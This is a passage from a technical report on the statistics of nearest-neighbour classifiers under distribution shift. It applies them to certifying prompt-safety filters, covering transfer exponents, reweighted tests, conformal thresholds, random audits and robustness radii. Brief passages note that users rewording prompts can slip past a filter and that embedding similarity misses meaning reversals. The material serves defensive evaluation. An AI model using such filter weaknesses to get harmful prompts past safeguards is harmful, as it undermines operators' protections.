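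In their example, the target is uniform on [−1, 1], the source is uniform on [−7/8, 7/8], and η(x) = (x + 1)/2. An eighth of target inputs lie outside the source's support, so the earlier exponents are infinite. But the vicinity of x = 1 extends down to 0.5, which is inside the source's range. The new exponent is therefore 1, the same as if the source covered all of [−1, 1], and k-NN's excess error falls to zero as the source sample grows.

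The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the source covered only [−0.4, 0.4]. The vicinity of x = 0.9 would start at 0.45, outside that interval, so the new exponent would also be infinite. But the exemplars nearest to 0.9 would lie close to 0.4, where η is 0.7, and with enough of them the vote would still give the right label. Fujikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can fail when the supports are far apart.

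A further test of the theory used synthetic data with 256 to 262,144 source examples and only ten target examples. With k chosen by the theory's formula, the excess error fell at the predicted rate. With k chosen according to the 2022 measure, it did not fall. The data and classifier were the same, so the difference came from k. An infinite exponent implies that source data are worthless, so the resulting k does not grow with the source sample.

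Fujikawa and colleagues prove that their exponent is never larger than the earlier ones, but their rate is not always faster. If source and target are both uniform on [−1, 1] and α = β = 1, their bound is of order n^(−1/2), up to a logarithm, while Kpotufe and Martinet's bound for doubling targets is of order n^(−2/3). The new bound has the extra β in its denominator even when the target is evenly spread.

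For a filter, the larger problem is that the vicinity depends on the unknown η. It also relies on η staying smooth across a region where the source has no labels. An operator would want to find out whether η does stay smooth there, for example on prompts in a new language.

### Labels that change without switching sides

Similar results hold for a limited kind of posterior drift. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, let the source and target have different regression functions, η_P and η_Q, over nearly the same inputs. Their main condition is that the two functions always lie on the same side of 1/2, so the best label never changes. What can change is how clearly the labels indicate it. They measure this with a relative signal exponent κ, which satisfies

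|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ C · |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^κ.

One example is crowdsourcing, where the public supplies many cheap labels and experts supply a few reliable ones. If the public flips each label at random 20% of the time, η_P(x) − 1/2 is 0.6 times η_Q(x) − 1/2. Then κ = 1, and the noise affects only the constant. A larger κ means that source labels are especially uninformative on borderline inputs.

With α for smoothness and β for the margin as before, the best rate is

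(n_P^((2α+d)/(2ακ+d)) + n_Q)^(−α(β+1)/(2α+d)).

For α = 1, d = 2 and κ = 2, a million source labels are again worth 10,000 target labels. If κ is below 1, source labels are clearer than target labels, and each is worth more than one target label.

Pooling the samples is no longer good enough, because source and target labels should get different weights. Cai and Wei's classifier finds the k_P nearest source examples and the k_Q nearest target examples separately, then takes a weighted vote. Their formulas set k_P and k_Q to the same fraction of their respective samples. With κ = 2, a million source labels and 10,000 target labels, the vote uses about 7,070 source examples and 70 target examples, and each target example counts about 12 times as much as each source example.

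These choices require α and κ, which are unknown in practice. Cai and Wei therefore give a second version that starts with the nearest training example and adds neighbours one at a time. At each step it divides the best-weighted vote's distance from a tie by the vote's noise level, and it stops when the square of this ratio exceeds (d + 3) ln(n_P + n_Q). This version needs none of the unknown exponents, and its rate is worse only by a logarithmic factor.

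The condition on sides excludes the posterior drift that operators worry about most, where the best label reverses. If a policy change causes this, as in the earlier example of a newly controlled chemical, adding old exemplars only strengthens the vote for the wrong label.

### Heavy tails and unbounded inputs

The transfer exponent assumes a space of finite diameter. Without that limit, the exponent is infinite whenever the target has a heavier tail than the source, because far enough out, the source's probability in any neighbourhood becomes negligible compared with the target's. An infinite exponent is too pessimistic if few target inputs lie that far out.

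Zamolodtchikov and Hang (2024), in *Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift*, study this case for regression, where the aim is to estimate a function such as η with a small squared error. Their density ratio exponent is a number s for which

∫ q(x)/p(x)^s dx

is finite, where p and q are the densities of the source and target. Here a larger number is better, unlike with γ.

A local version of k-NN uses fewer neighbours where source data are sparse. Up to logarithms, the squared error of ordinary k-NN falls at least as fast as n^(−s/(s+1)), and that of the local version at least as fast as n^(−s), except that neither bound falls faster than the usual rate of n^(−2α/(2α+d)). For example, if source and target inputs follow exponential distributions with means of 1 and 1.25, the density ratio is unbounded and s can be anything below 0.8. With α = d = 1, reducing the bound tenfold then takes about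 180 times as much data for ordinary k-NN and about 32 times as much for the local version, which is the same as without a shift.

The local rule sets k(x) in proportion to (n · p(x))^(2α/(2α+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With a million exemplars and α = d = 1, it uses about 10,000 neighbours where the density is 1 and 100 where it is 0.001. Gadat and colleagues had proposed a similar rule for classification but left open how errors in the estimated density would affect it. Zamolodtchikov and Hang prove their rate with an estimated density, calculated from the distance to roughly the (ln n)-th nearest exemplar. However, their model assumes that the noise is independent of the input, whereas the noise in 0/1 labels depends on η(x), so the result does not transfer directly to classifiers.

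*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) adds lower bounds that match the local rule's error up to logarithmic factors. It also identifies cases where source and target data are more useful together than separately. In Kpotufe and Martinet's formula, combining the samples improves on the better of the two by at most a constant factor. Zhou and Yang (2025) had already found, in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, that the gain can be much larger when the density ratio is unbounded.

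Zamolodtchikov's theory gives the size of the gain. Suppose the inputs are single numbers above 1, the probability of exceeding x is x^(−5) for the source and x^(−3) for the target, and α = 1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a million source labels alone give a squared error of 0.001, as do about 32,000 target labels alone. Using both sets gives 0.00056. The source labels cover the crowded region near 1 well, while the target labels reach farther into the tail.

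Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, uses neighbours to estimate an average over the target instead of a label for each input. The average could be the expected loss of a finished classifier, which is closer to what an operator needs. Each of m unlabelled target inputs borrows the average loss of its k nearest labelled source examples, and the estimate is the mean of the borrowed values. Its mean squared error is at most a constant times

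1/m + 1/n + (k/n)^min(1, 2ℓ/d),

where ℓ, at most 1, measures how smoothly the expected loss varies with the input. The best choice is usually k = 1. Each borrowed loss is then very noisy, but the noise averages out over the target inputs, whereas a larger k would bring in examples from farther away.

This result holds for unbounded inputs and for a target with a heavier tail than the source, as long as the tail is less than about twice as heavy. For exponential distributions, the target's mean must be less than double the source's. Viel also proves that some condition of this kind is necessary, because no estimator can achieve the 1/n rate if the tails are too mismatched, however smooth the function is.

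A classifier's error rate, though, may not meet the smoothness condition. The chance of an error is η(x) on one side of the decision boundary and 1 − η(x) on the other, so it jumps at the boundary unless η is 1/2 there. The bound also weakens in high dimensions. With a million source examples, d = 10 and ℓ = 1, the last term alone corresponds to an error of about 25 percentage points, before including the unknown constant.

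### Embeddings that bring source and target together

All of these measures take the distance as given, but a shift that seems impossible to handle in one embedding may be harmless in another. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) study when k-NN in a well-chosen embedding can work on a target whose original inputs do not overlap with the source.

They assume that at least one embedding in a given collection meets three conditions:

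1. It keeps the information needed to classify source inputs as well as possible, and it separates the source classes by some margin ρ.
2. It places every target input closer than ρ/Λ to a source input, for a fixed Λ greater than 2.
3. Source and target inputs less than ρ/2 apart have the same best label.

Given such an embedding, k-NN using only source labels approaches the Bayes error on the target as the sample grows. Every target input has source inputs nearby, and the margin keeps source inputs with other labels away from it, so the nearby labels are correct. The theorem needs no density ratio or transfer exponent.

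The difficulty is identifying a suitable embedding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane and two candidate embeddings, one keeping only the horizontal coordinate and the other only the vertical. If the horizontal coordinate mixes up the source classes, source labels are enough to rule it out. If both coordinates separate the source classes but the horizontal one puts target points far from source points, unlabelled target data are enough to rule it out. If both coordinates pass these tests but would label the target differently, choosing between them requires target labels.

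This pattern provably holds in general. Source labels are enough when every embedding that meets the first condition also meets the other two. Otherwise, any method that succeeds on the given problem fails on an almost identical one, where, for arbitrarily large samples, its excess error is above 25 percentage points with probability at least 1/4. Unlabelled target data are enough when every embedding that meets the first two conditions also meets the third.

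When target labels are necessary, the procedure is to build a k-NN classifier from source data in each candidate embedding and keep the one with the fewest errors on the labelled target sample. The number of target labels that guarantees an excess error of at most ε is of order

(D ln(n + D) + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where n is the source sample size. D is the distance dimension, which is the VC dimension of the comparisons "are these two inputs farther apart than those two?" that the candidate embeddings can produce. For embeddings that keep 10 out of 384 coordinates, D is at most about 86. With a million source examples and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 480,000 target labels, before an unspecified constant. That is far more than a held-out test of one finished classifier would need.

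The three conditions are still useful for thinking about an exemplar-based filter. An operator can roughly check the second without labels by measuring how far new inputs lie from the exemplars. In Ronchetti's audit of kNNGuard, the mean distance to the nearest exemplars rose sharply for long HaluBench inputs, which suggests that the embedding did not place long and short inputs close together. The third condition concerns the labels of target inputs, so small distances cannot show that it holds.

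### Why these rates do not certify a filter

An operator would need to know the constants in a rate to turn it into a certificate. In the worked case, with γ = 2 and a million source labels, the bound on excess error was 1% with the constant set to 1. A constant of 5 would make the bound 5%, and a constant of 100 would make it vacuous. The theorems prove only that some finite constant exists. The operator would also need to know the Bayes error under Q.

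Nobody can determine γ from a sample either. Kpotufe and Martinet say that it is unknown in practice, but they give a method that requests target labels where they are useful and does not require γ. Like the Lipschitz constant c, γ can depend on a region so small that a sample usually misses it. If one target input in 100 million lies outside the source's support, γ is infinite and the bound gives source labels almost no value, even though such inputs barely affect the error rate.

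A small γ can be just as misleading. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up half of the harmful prompts in deployment but only one in two million source examples, and the two distributions are otherwise similar. The density ratio is bounded by about a million, so γ is 0, the best possible value. Yet a million exemplars drawn from the source would include no prompt of that kind about 61% of the time, and the filter could then miss every such prompt in deployment.

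## Renewing a certificate with deployment data

Once a filter is in use, its operator can collect data from the target distribution Q. Every prompt that reaches the filter is an unlabelled input, so collecting these takes almost no effort, but people have to spend time labelling them. Methods that need fewer labels from deployment require more assumptions.

### Reweighting an old test

Importance weighting corrects an old test with unlabelled deployment inputs. It uses the identity behind the earlier density-ratio bound,

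R_Q(h) = E_P[w(X)r(X)],

where r(x) is the probability that the filter errs at x, and w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the ratio of the input densities under Q and P.

The operator can therefore estimate the target error by averaging w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ over the source test examples, where Lᵢ is 1 if the filter misclassifies example i and 0 otherwise. The identity holds only if η is unchanged and the source covers every input that occurs in deployment, since w(x) divides by p(x).

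The same weights can be used to estimate a miss rate. If η is unchanged, the density ratio among harmful inputs is w(x) times a constant, which cancels if the operator divides by the total weight. The harmful test prompts must be a random sample of the source's harmful traffic, because a hand-picked collection has no density p to divide by.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 harmful test prompts, of which ten ask for help with forging documents. In deployment, such requests grow from 0.1% of harmful traffic to half of it. To match this shift, each of the ten gets a weight of 500 and each of the other 9,990 a weight of about 0.5. One miss among the ten then adds 5 percentage points to the estimated miss rate, while one miss among the others adds 0.005 points. If the filter misses 10% of forgery requests, there is a 35% chance that it catches all ten, and the estimate then leaves out 5 points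 of the true miss rate.

A common summary of this problem is the effective sample size,

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²),

which is about 40 here. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, call the formula a heuristic, and in this example it is too generous. Forty independent prompts without a miss would give a 95% upper bound of 7.2%. Ten forgery requests without a miss are consistent with a miss rate of 25.9% on that kind, and so with 12.9% overall.

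The weights are usually unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell source inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives x a probability c of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is c/(1 − c). Large weights are very sensitive to c. A probability of 0.998 gives a weight of 499, while 0.996 gives 249. In their experiment, one type of classifier sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped the probabilities at 0.99. Errors in the weights cause errors in the estimate, so the result is a certificate only if someone can bound the errors in the weights.

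### Weighted conformal prediction

The filter for the ball in the maze set its threshold by ranking the danger scores of known hazards. The argument for that threshold depended on a new hazard being equally likely to take any place in the ranking, which is no longer true under covariate shift. Weighted conformal prediction replaces the equal probabilities with weighted ones.

To derive the weights, suppose we pool n source examples with one target example and don't record which is the target. If example i is the target, the joint density is q(xᵢ) times the product of p over the other examples, times label probabilities that are the same whichever example is the target. Dividing by those label probabilities and by the product of p over all the examples leaves w(xᵢ). Example i is therefore the target with probability w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights.

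For a filter with a target miss rate of α, the rule is to compute

(total weight of harmful calibration prompts scoring no higher than x, plus w(x)) / (total weight of all harmful calibration prompts, plus w(x))

and to let the prompt x through only if the result is at most α. With the correct weights, a new harmful prompt gets through with probability at most α. Like the unweighted guarantee, this is an average over calibration samples.

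The rule blocks poorly covered inputs. In the forgery example, a new forgery request has a weight of 500 and the calibration prompts have a total weight of 10,000, so the result is at least 500/10,500, or 4.8%. With α = 2%, the filter has to block all prompts with that weight, including harmless ones, regardless of their scores.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. Their prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and they repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of values without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial shift in the inputs. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, and the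 smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference. However, density ratios are much harder to estimate in high dimensions, and a typical sentence embedding has 384 coordinates.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that coverage is correct only if the shift is a covariate shift and the density ratio is accurate. If only the share of harmful inputs changes, a related method described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* uses weights that depend on the label instead. The target distribution must also not depend on the calibration data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses the case where it does, known as feedback covariate shift. Users who reword prompts to get past a filter create this kind of dependence, because the calibration data determined what the filter blocks.

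### Borrowing labels from the nearest source example

Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, avoid estimating weights. As in Viel's method with k = 1, each of m unlabelled deployment inputs borrows from the nearest of n labelled source examples, but it takes that example's label instead of its loss. The operator then tests the filter on the m inputs as if the borrowed labels were real. The mean squared error of the resulting estimate is at most

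C · (1/m + n^(−2/d) + 1/n).

The first term comes from having only m deployment inputs, the middle term from the distance to the nearest source example, and the last from noise in the source labels. That distance is typically of order n^(−1/d). With C = 1, keeping the error from distance to about 1 percentage point takes a million source examples in three dimensions and ten billion in five.

The bound assumes that η is unchanged, that source and target inputs occupy the same bounded region, and that the source density stays above a positive level there. As in Viel's theorem, the expected loss must also vary smoothly with the input, which a classifier's error rate may not do. C depends on these unknown properties, so the operator cannot calculate the bound's value.

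Borrowing labels also weights the source examples. If one example is the nearest neighbour of 300 out of 10,000 deployment inputs, its label counts 300 times, and a mistake in it shifts the estimate by 3 percentage points. The labelled source examples must also be separate from the filter's bank of exemplars. A 1-NN filter copies the label of the nearest exemplar, so its measured error would be zero if the same exemplars supplied the borrowed labels.

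None of these methods can detect a change in η, because the old examples keep their old labels however the operator weights them. The methods differ when a prompt is in a language that the source lacks. Importance weighting leaves the prompt out of the estimate, because there is no test example in that language to weight. Nearest-neighbour sampling gives it the label of some distant example. Weighted conformal prediction blocks it if its estimated weight is large enough.

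### Methods that can reject the task

The methods mentioned earlier that may reject a task belong to a framework called testable learning with distribution shift. Such a method must accept if the source and target inputs have the same distribution. If it accepts, with high probability the target error is at most λ + opt + ε. Here opt is the lowest source error of any classifier in a chosen class F, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in F achieves.

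This guarantee is loose even without a shift. If the best classifier in F errs 2% of the time on both distributions, λ is 4% and opt is 2%, so the bound is 6% plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the opt term by using a different measure, the shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier h:

the largest value, over all f in F, of Pr_Q(h(X) ≠ f(X)) − Pr_P(Y ≠ f(X)).

It is small if, for each f, h disagrees with f on target inputs at most slightly more often than f is wrong on the source. Its definition uses no target labels, so the available data can in principle determine its value.

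To prove the new bound, let f* be the member of F that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either f* is wrong too or h and f* disagree. The probability that f* is wrong is its target error, and the probability that they disagree is at most the source error of f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The two errors of f* add up to λ, so the target error of h is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error. In the example, the bound falls from 6% to 4%, plus a small ε in each case.

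One such method multiplies the classifier's output by products of the input's coordinates and averages the results. It rejects if any of these averages differs too much between source and target inputs. The inequality above holds for any h, including a k-NN filter, but F has to be simple because the number of examples required depends on how well F can fit random labels. The class of all 1-NN classifiers can fit them perfectly.

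Even simple classes can require a lot of resources. Stavropoulos proves that the resources needed grow at least like d^(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent, when F consists of classifiers with a flat boundary and the source inputs follow a d-dimensional Gaussian. The bound covers the broad family of algorithms that learn from approximate averages. With d = 384, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1, it is about 10^26.

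Acceptance also leaves λ unknown. If a new rule reverses the correct label for 3% of the traffic but the inputs stay the same, the method has to accept. Every classifier is then wrong about each of the relabelled inputs either before or after the change, so λ is at least 3%.

### Labels where source neighbours are scarce

An operator who can get some labels may want to use them on inputs that the source covers poorly. *Active Nearest Neighbors in Changing Environments* (Berlind and Urner, 2015) gives a method for choosing these inputs. It combines the labelled source examples with unlabelled target inputs and finds the k′ nearest neighbours of each target input in the combined set. If fewer than k of these neighbours are source examples, a person labels the input. The final classifier is ordinary k-NN on all the labelled examples.

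The labelled examples then form a cover, meaning that every target input in the sample either has a label itself or has at least k labelled examples among its k′ nearest neighbours. It follows that any new input x has at least k labelled examples within distance 3r, where r is the distance from x to its k′-th nearest target input in the sample. If at least k of these k′ nearest inputs have labels, x has k labelled examples within r. Otherwise, at least one of them, z, is unlabelled. All k′ inputs lie within 2r of z, so z's own k′ nearest neighbours do too, and at least k of those have labels. By the triangle inequality, these labelled examples lie within 3r of x.

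As a result, Berlind and Urner can bound the target error without measuring the distance between source and target. The bound depends on the size of the unlabelled target sample, the smoothness of η and the extent of the target's support. A larger shift increases the number of labels needed rather than the bound.

In a simulation with 3,200 source examples, about half of the target region lay outside the source's support, and the method selected almost no inputs inside that support. A second experiment used image classification with 40 classes and six pairs of source and target collections. A version of the method that chose a smaller cover beat a classifier that used source data alone on all six pairs. It also beat a classifier that combined the source data with the same number of randomly chosen target labels on four pairs, and did about equally well on the other two.

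Kpotufe and Martinet extend the method with a k-2k cover, in which k′ is 2k. With k = 5, an unlabelled prompt needs no label if at least five of its ten nearest neighbours, counting the prompt itself, have labels. They require the cover to work for a range of values of k, each double the last, and the classifier selects among them separately for each query. This attains the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowledge of the transfer exponent γ, the smoothness or the margin.

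They also prove when no labels are necessary. With high probability, the method selects no target inputs if

n_P^(d/(d+γ)) ≥ C · n_Q,

where n_P is the number of source examples and n_Q is the number of unlabelled target inputs. With a million source examples, d = 2 and C = 1, the method can handle a million target inputs without a label if γ = 0, but only 1,000 if γ = 2. In the latter case, the earlier rate valued the same source sample at 10,000 target labels (for α = β = 1). With several thousand target inputs, the method may therefore select some whose labels bring little benefit.

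For a filter with short exemplars, this procedure would tend to select long prompts, whose neighbours are mostly other long prompts, and so move the filter towards a length-matched bank. This improves the filter but doesn't certify it, because the selected inputs come from sparsely covered regions and so are not a random test sample. The procedure also selects nothing where old exemplars are plentiful, even if a policy change has made their labels wrong.

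### A fresh labelled audit

An operator can renew a certificate by drawing inputs uniformly at random from a period's traffic, whatever the filter decided about them, and having people label them under the current policy. The ordinary held-out bound then applies to the fixed filter for that period, even if η has changed or the supports do not overlap. New subjects and reworded attacks enter the sample in proportion to their share of the traffic.

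*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this idea to power grids. Grid operators want to know whether losing any single line would overload another. They can check one outage at a time with a full power-flow calculation, and a faster approximation gives each outage a danger score. To save time, operators skip the full calculation for outages with low scores.

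Manoharan first tried a threshold certificate. It uses past data to set the highest threshold at which at most 15% of the skipped outages cause an overload. On two of three test networks, that share reached 50% to 86% once the grid was under more stress, as the same score now meant a higher risk. Adjusting the threshold as results came in still left the overload rate at around 50% or more on the largest network. In one group of outages that all caused overloads, 97% had scores that predicted none, so no threshold could separate them from safe outages.

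The audited method runs again at every control decision:

1. Choose a random sample of the possible outages and run the full calculation on each.
2. Consider the possible thresholds in order, starting with the one that skips the fewest outages.
3. For each threshold, compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on the overload rate from the audited outages below it. Stop at the first threshold where the bound exceeds the limit α, and use the one before it.
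4. Run the full calculation on every outage above the chosen threshold, and skip the rest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share α of the outages below the threshold cause an overload. The proof's only source of randomness is the sampling in step 1, so the grid's condition can change in any way between decisions. Testing many thresholds does not require dividing δ among them, because the procedure can end up with a bad threshold only if it first accepts the earliest bad one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

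The table shows results on the largest network after a change in how the grid was run, with α = 15% and δ = 10%.

| Method | Overload rate among outages skipped without a check | Share of full calculations run |
|---|---|---|
| Skip every outage that the approximation predicts is safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| Threshold from past data | 67.1% | Almost none |
| Check the outages with the highest scores | 6.8% | 47% |
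| Audited threshold | 1.1% | 47% |

Checking the outages with the highest scores happened to work, but it offers no guarantee, and without an audit the operator would not know how many outages to check. With a poor score, the audited method runs more full calculations but remains safe. On another network, a cost-cutting control policy raised the overall overload rate from 30% to 61%. The audited method kept the rate among skipped outages at 4.3%, but it ran 84% of the full calculations.

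At δ = 10%, the audit must include at least 15 outages below the threshold to certify a limit of 15%, and at least 45 for a limit of 5%, even if none of them causes an overload. On the smallest network, the method could not certify the 5% limit for any decision, so it checked everything.

### Stable errors at a given score

Some systems have to decide before anyone can supply labels. In *SAFEVPR*, Sier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study robots that recognise places by finding the most similar stored sequence of images. The robot must then decide whether to trust the match, using a threshold that it may have learned by day but needs to apply at night.

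Their method offers no formal guarantee under such a shift. It relies on the false-match rate among accepted matches staying roughly the same from calibration to deployment. They write this as

deployment rate = calibration rate + drift,

and measure the drift for two scores. One is the cosine similarity between whole images. The other is the share of small image patches that are each other's best match and clearly better than the runner-up. In 23 test setups, the largest increase was 0.049 for the patch score and 0.358 for cosine similarity. If 5% of accepted matches are false in calibration, increases of this size would raise the rate to 9.9% and 40.8%.

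The patch score with separate thresholds for five score ranges kept false matches within a 10% limit in all 23 setups. Cosine similarity stayed within the limit in 14 setups with a single threshold and in 22 with separate thresholds. Another published score separated true from false matches equally well on average, but broke the limit in five of the 20 setups where Sier and colleagues tested it with separate thresholds, so good separation does not guarantee stability.

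Measuring drift requires labels from the new conditions, so good performance under past shifts doesn't guarantee good performance under the next one. When the calibration data came entirely from other datasets, three of the 23 setups exceeded the limit on false matches, with 24% to 33% of their accepted matches being false. Sier and colleagues suggest adding a small labelled sample from the new environment to the calibration data. They also tried weighted conformal prediction, but a few large weights dominated and the system rejected nearly every match.

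An operator of a prompt filter could run a similar check by measuring how often prompts at a given distance from the exemplars are harmful, and comparing that rate across languages and types of attack. Ronchetti's results suggest that this rate would change with prompt length, since kNNGuard's hidden-state score was nearly perfect on short hallucination examples and close to chance on long ones.

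### What an audit costs a prompt filter

A full power-flow calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on one of Manoharan's networks, and overloads are common, occurring in 4% to 63% of outages. Harmful prompts are much rarer, and people have to label them.

Manoharan's certificate also bounds the share of bad cases among those skipped. For a prompt filter, the equivalent is the share of harmful prompts among those it allows, which is tiny whenever harmful prompts are rare. Bounding the miss rate takes more work. Suppose a filter receives a million prompts in a month, 1,000 of them harmful. It blocks 900 of the harmful prompts and 1% of the harmless ones, so it blocks 10,890 in total and allows 989,110.

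Reviewing only the blocked prompts would reveal the 900 correct blocks and all the false alarms, but none of the 100 misses. Test data collected this way would give a measured miss rate of zero however many harmful prompts got through, and any exemplars would come only from regions where the filter already blocks.

The operator therefore has to sample allowed prompts as well. A random sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful prompt on average, with a 36% chance of containing none. If the operator finds none, the upper bound is 296 for the number of misses and 24.8% for the miss rate. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten harmful prompts, and finding ten lowers the bound on the miss rate to 15.7%, compared with a true rate of 10%.

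Sampling suspicious prompts more heavily has a limited benefit. The operator chooses the sampling rates, so the weights needed to correct for them are known exactly, unlike the weights for covariate shift. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 1% of allowed prompts closest to the harmful exemplars. The operator labels all 9,891 of those and uses the remaining 90,109 labels on a random sample of the rest, which would contain about two harmful prompts. Finding two gives a bound of about 14.2%. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the prompts farther from the exemplars, and only a large random sample can reduce it.

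The certificate then goes out of date as traffic changes. It covers the average miss rate over the sampled period, so a weekly rate of 2% could mean no misses for six days and 14% on the seventh, if the volume of harmful traffic is the same each day. To extend the certificate to the following week, the operator must assume a limit on the total variation distance between the two weeks' harmful traffic and add that limit to the bound.

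The grid operator avoids this problem by auditing before deciding what to skip. A chatbot's filter has to act on each prompt immediately, so an audit can only cover prompts it has already handled. A team that uses a filter to screen a batch of documents overnight could follow the grid operator's procedure by labelling a random sample, setting the threshold, and sending every document above it to a person before releasing the rest.

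## Guarantees for single inputs and regions

A bound on an error rate describes an average over a population, so it can fail when the population changes. A guarantee about a single input can avoid this problem by using only the distances between that input and the stored exemplars. The exemplars don't need to be a random sample, so the guarantee applies equally well when they are hand-picked.

### How far an input can move before its label changes

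Suppose a 1-NN filter has labelled an input x. Let a be the distance from x to the nearest exemplar with the predicted label, and b the distance to the nearest exemplar with the other label. If b is greater than a + 2r, every input within distance r of x gets the same label as x. Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, prove this with the triangle inequality:

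1. Move x by at most r, to x′. The exemplar at distance a from x is at most a + r from x′.
2. Every exemplar with the other label was at least b from x, so it is at least b − r from x′.
3. Since b − r is greater than a + r, the nearest exemplar to x′ still has the predicted label.

In the six-exemplar example near the start of this report, the query at (2, 2) is at distance 1 from exemplar A, which has label 1. The nearest exemplar with label 0 is B, at distance 2. Moving the query by less than (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 therefore cannot change its 1-NN label.

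Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, show that the same argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. For straight-line distance there is a sharper formula,

(b² − a²) / (2 × the distance between the two exemplars),

which measures how far x is from the flat boundary halfway between them. The guaranteed radius is the smallest value of this formula over all exemplars with the other label. In the example, B gives the smallest value, 3/(2√5), or 0.67. This is the exact answer, because a move of that length to (2.6, 1.7) puts the query as close to B as to A.

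*Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) gives a polynomial-time method for computing the exact radius for 1-NN, but the radius is still hard to compute for larger k. The simpler bound, however, extends to any odd k. With k = 3, the winning label is the one whose second-nearest exemplar is closer, so a and b become the distances to the second-nearest exemplar of each label. In the example these are 2.24 for label 0 and 3 for label 1, so no move shorter than 0.38 changes the 3-NN label.

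Many filters use cosine distance, which violates the triangle inequality. Vectors at angles of 0°, 45° and 90° have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours but 1 between the outer two. The remedy is to scale every embedding to length 1 and use the straight-line distance, which equals

√(2 × cosine distance).

This conversion keeps the order of the neighbours. Suppose the nearest harmful exemplar is at a cosine distance of 0.08 and the nearest harmless one at 0.32. The straight-line distances are 0.4 and 0.8, so the radius, half their difference, is 0.2. Any text with a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the prompt therefore gets the same label. Halving the gap between the cosine distances does not give a valid guarantee. It would give 0.12, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.88, but a text with a similarity of 0.978 can already get the other label if the two exemplars lie on opposite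 sides of the prompt.

Editing the bank can change these radii, but a filter can recompute the radius for each new prompt without anyone having to label a new test set.

### A stable label can be wrong

The proof does not use the true label of x, so even a misclassified input can have a large radius. Hagai and Weiss tested 1-NN on 45 pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, such as dogs and frogs, using pixel distances. 1-NN classified 75% of new images correctly, and 53% remained correct under every change of length up to 1.74. A change of that size is barely visible. A neural network trained to resist small changes classified 95% of new images correctly, but only 14% remained correct when attacked with changes of the same size. 1-NN also classified 100% of its stored images correctly under attack, but that result is not evidence about new inputs.

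To guarantee a correct label, we need an assumption about the true classes. Suppose that any two inputs with different true labels are more than r apart, and that the exemplars are labelled correctly. Then 1-NN is correct on every input within r of an exemplar, because the input's nearest exemplar is also within r and so must have the same true label. This separation assumption is a strict form of the smoothness of η assumed in earlier bounds, since η can only be 0 or 1 and must be equal at any two inputs within r of each other.

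Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for such separation in four image collections. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, about seven times the size of the changes attackers usually make in experiments. In SVHN, a collection of house numbers, the smallest such distance was 0.094, but only after three of the 73,257 training images were removed. Two of those were copies of the same image with different labels, so the distance between them was zero. Yang and colleagues point out that separation in a sample doesn't prove that the underlying distributions are separated.

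Separation also helps little when new inputs are far from the exemplars. If the CIFAR-10 classes are separated, every image that 1-NN misclassified must have been at least as far from every stored image as the classes are from each other.

Hagai and Weiss cite a result from *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) that, when the classes overlap, the share of inputs on which 1-NN is both correct and stable approaches zero as the sample grows. Wherever η lies strictly between 0 and 1, exemplars with both labels eventually appear arbitrarily close to every input, so the gap b − a shrinks to zero.

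### Whether embeddings keep harmful and harmless texts apart

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a text and barely move its embedding. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check meant to detect when rewriting an instruction changes its meaning. The check raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite falls below 0.60. In one instruction about patients with chest tightness, Frias replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug". The similarity was 0.9608, a straight-line distance of 0.28. The check missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test.

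These results leave no useful value of r for that embedding. The closest altered instruction had a similarity of 0.9997 to its original, which is a distance of about 0.02. The closest of 15 faithful rewrites had a similarity of 0.993, or a distance of 0.12. Any r small enough to exclude all the altered instructions would also exclude all the faithful rewrites.

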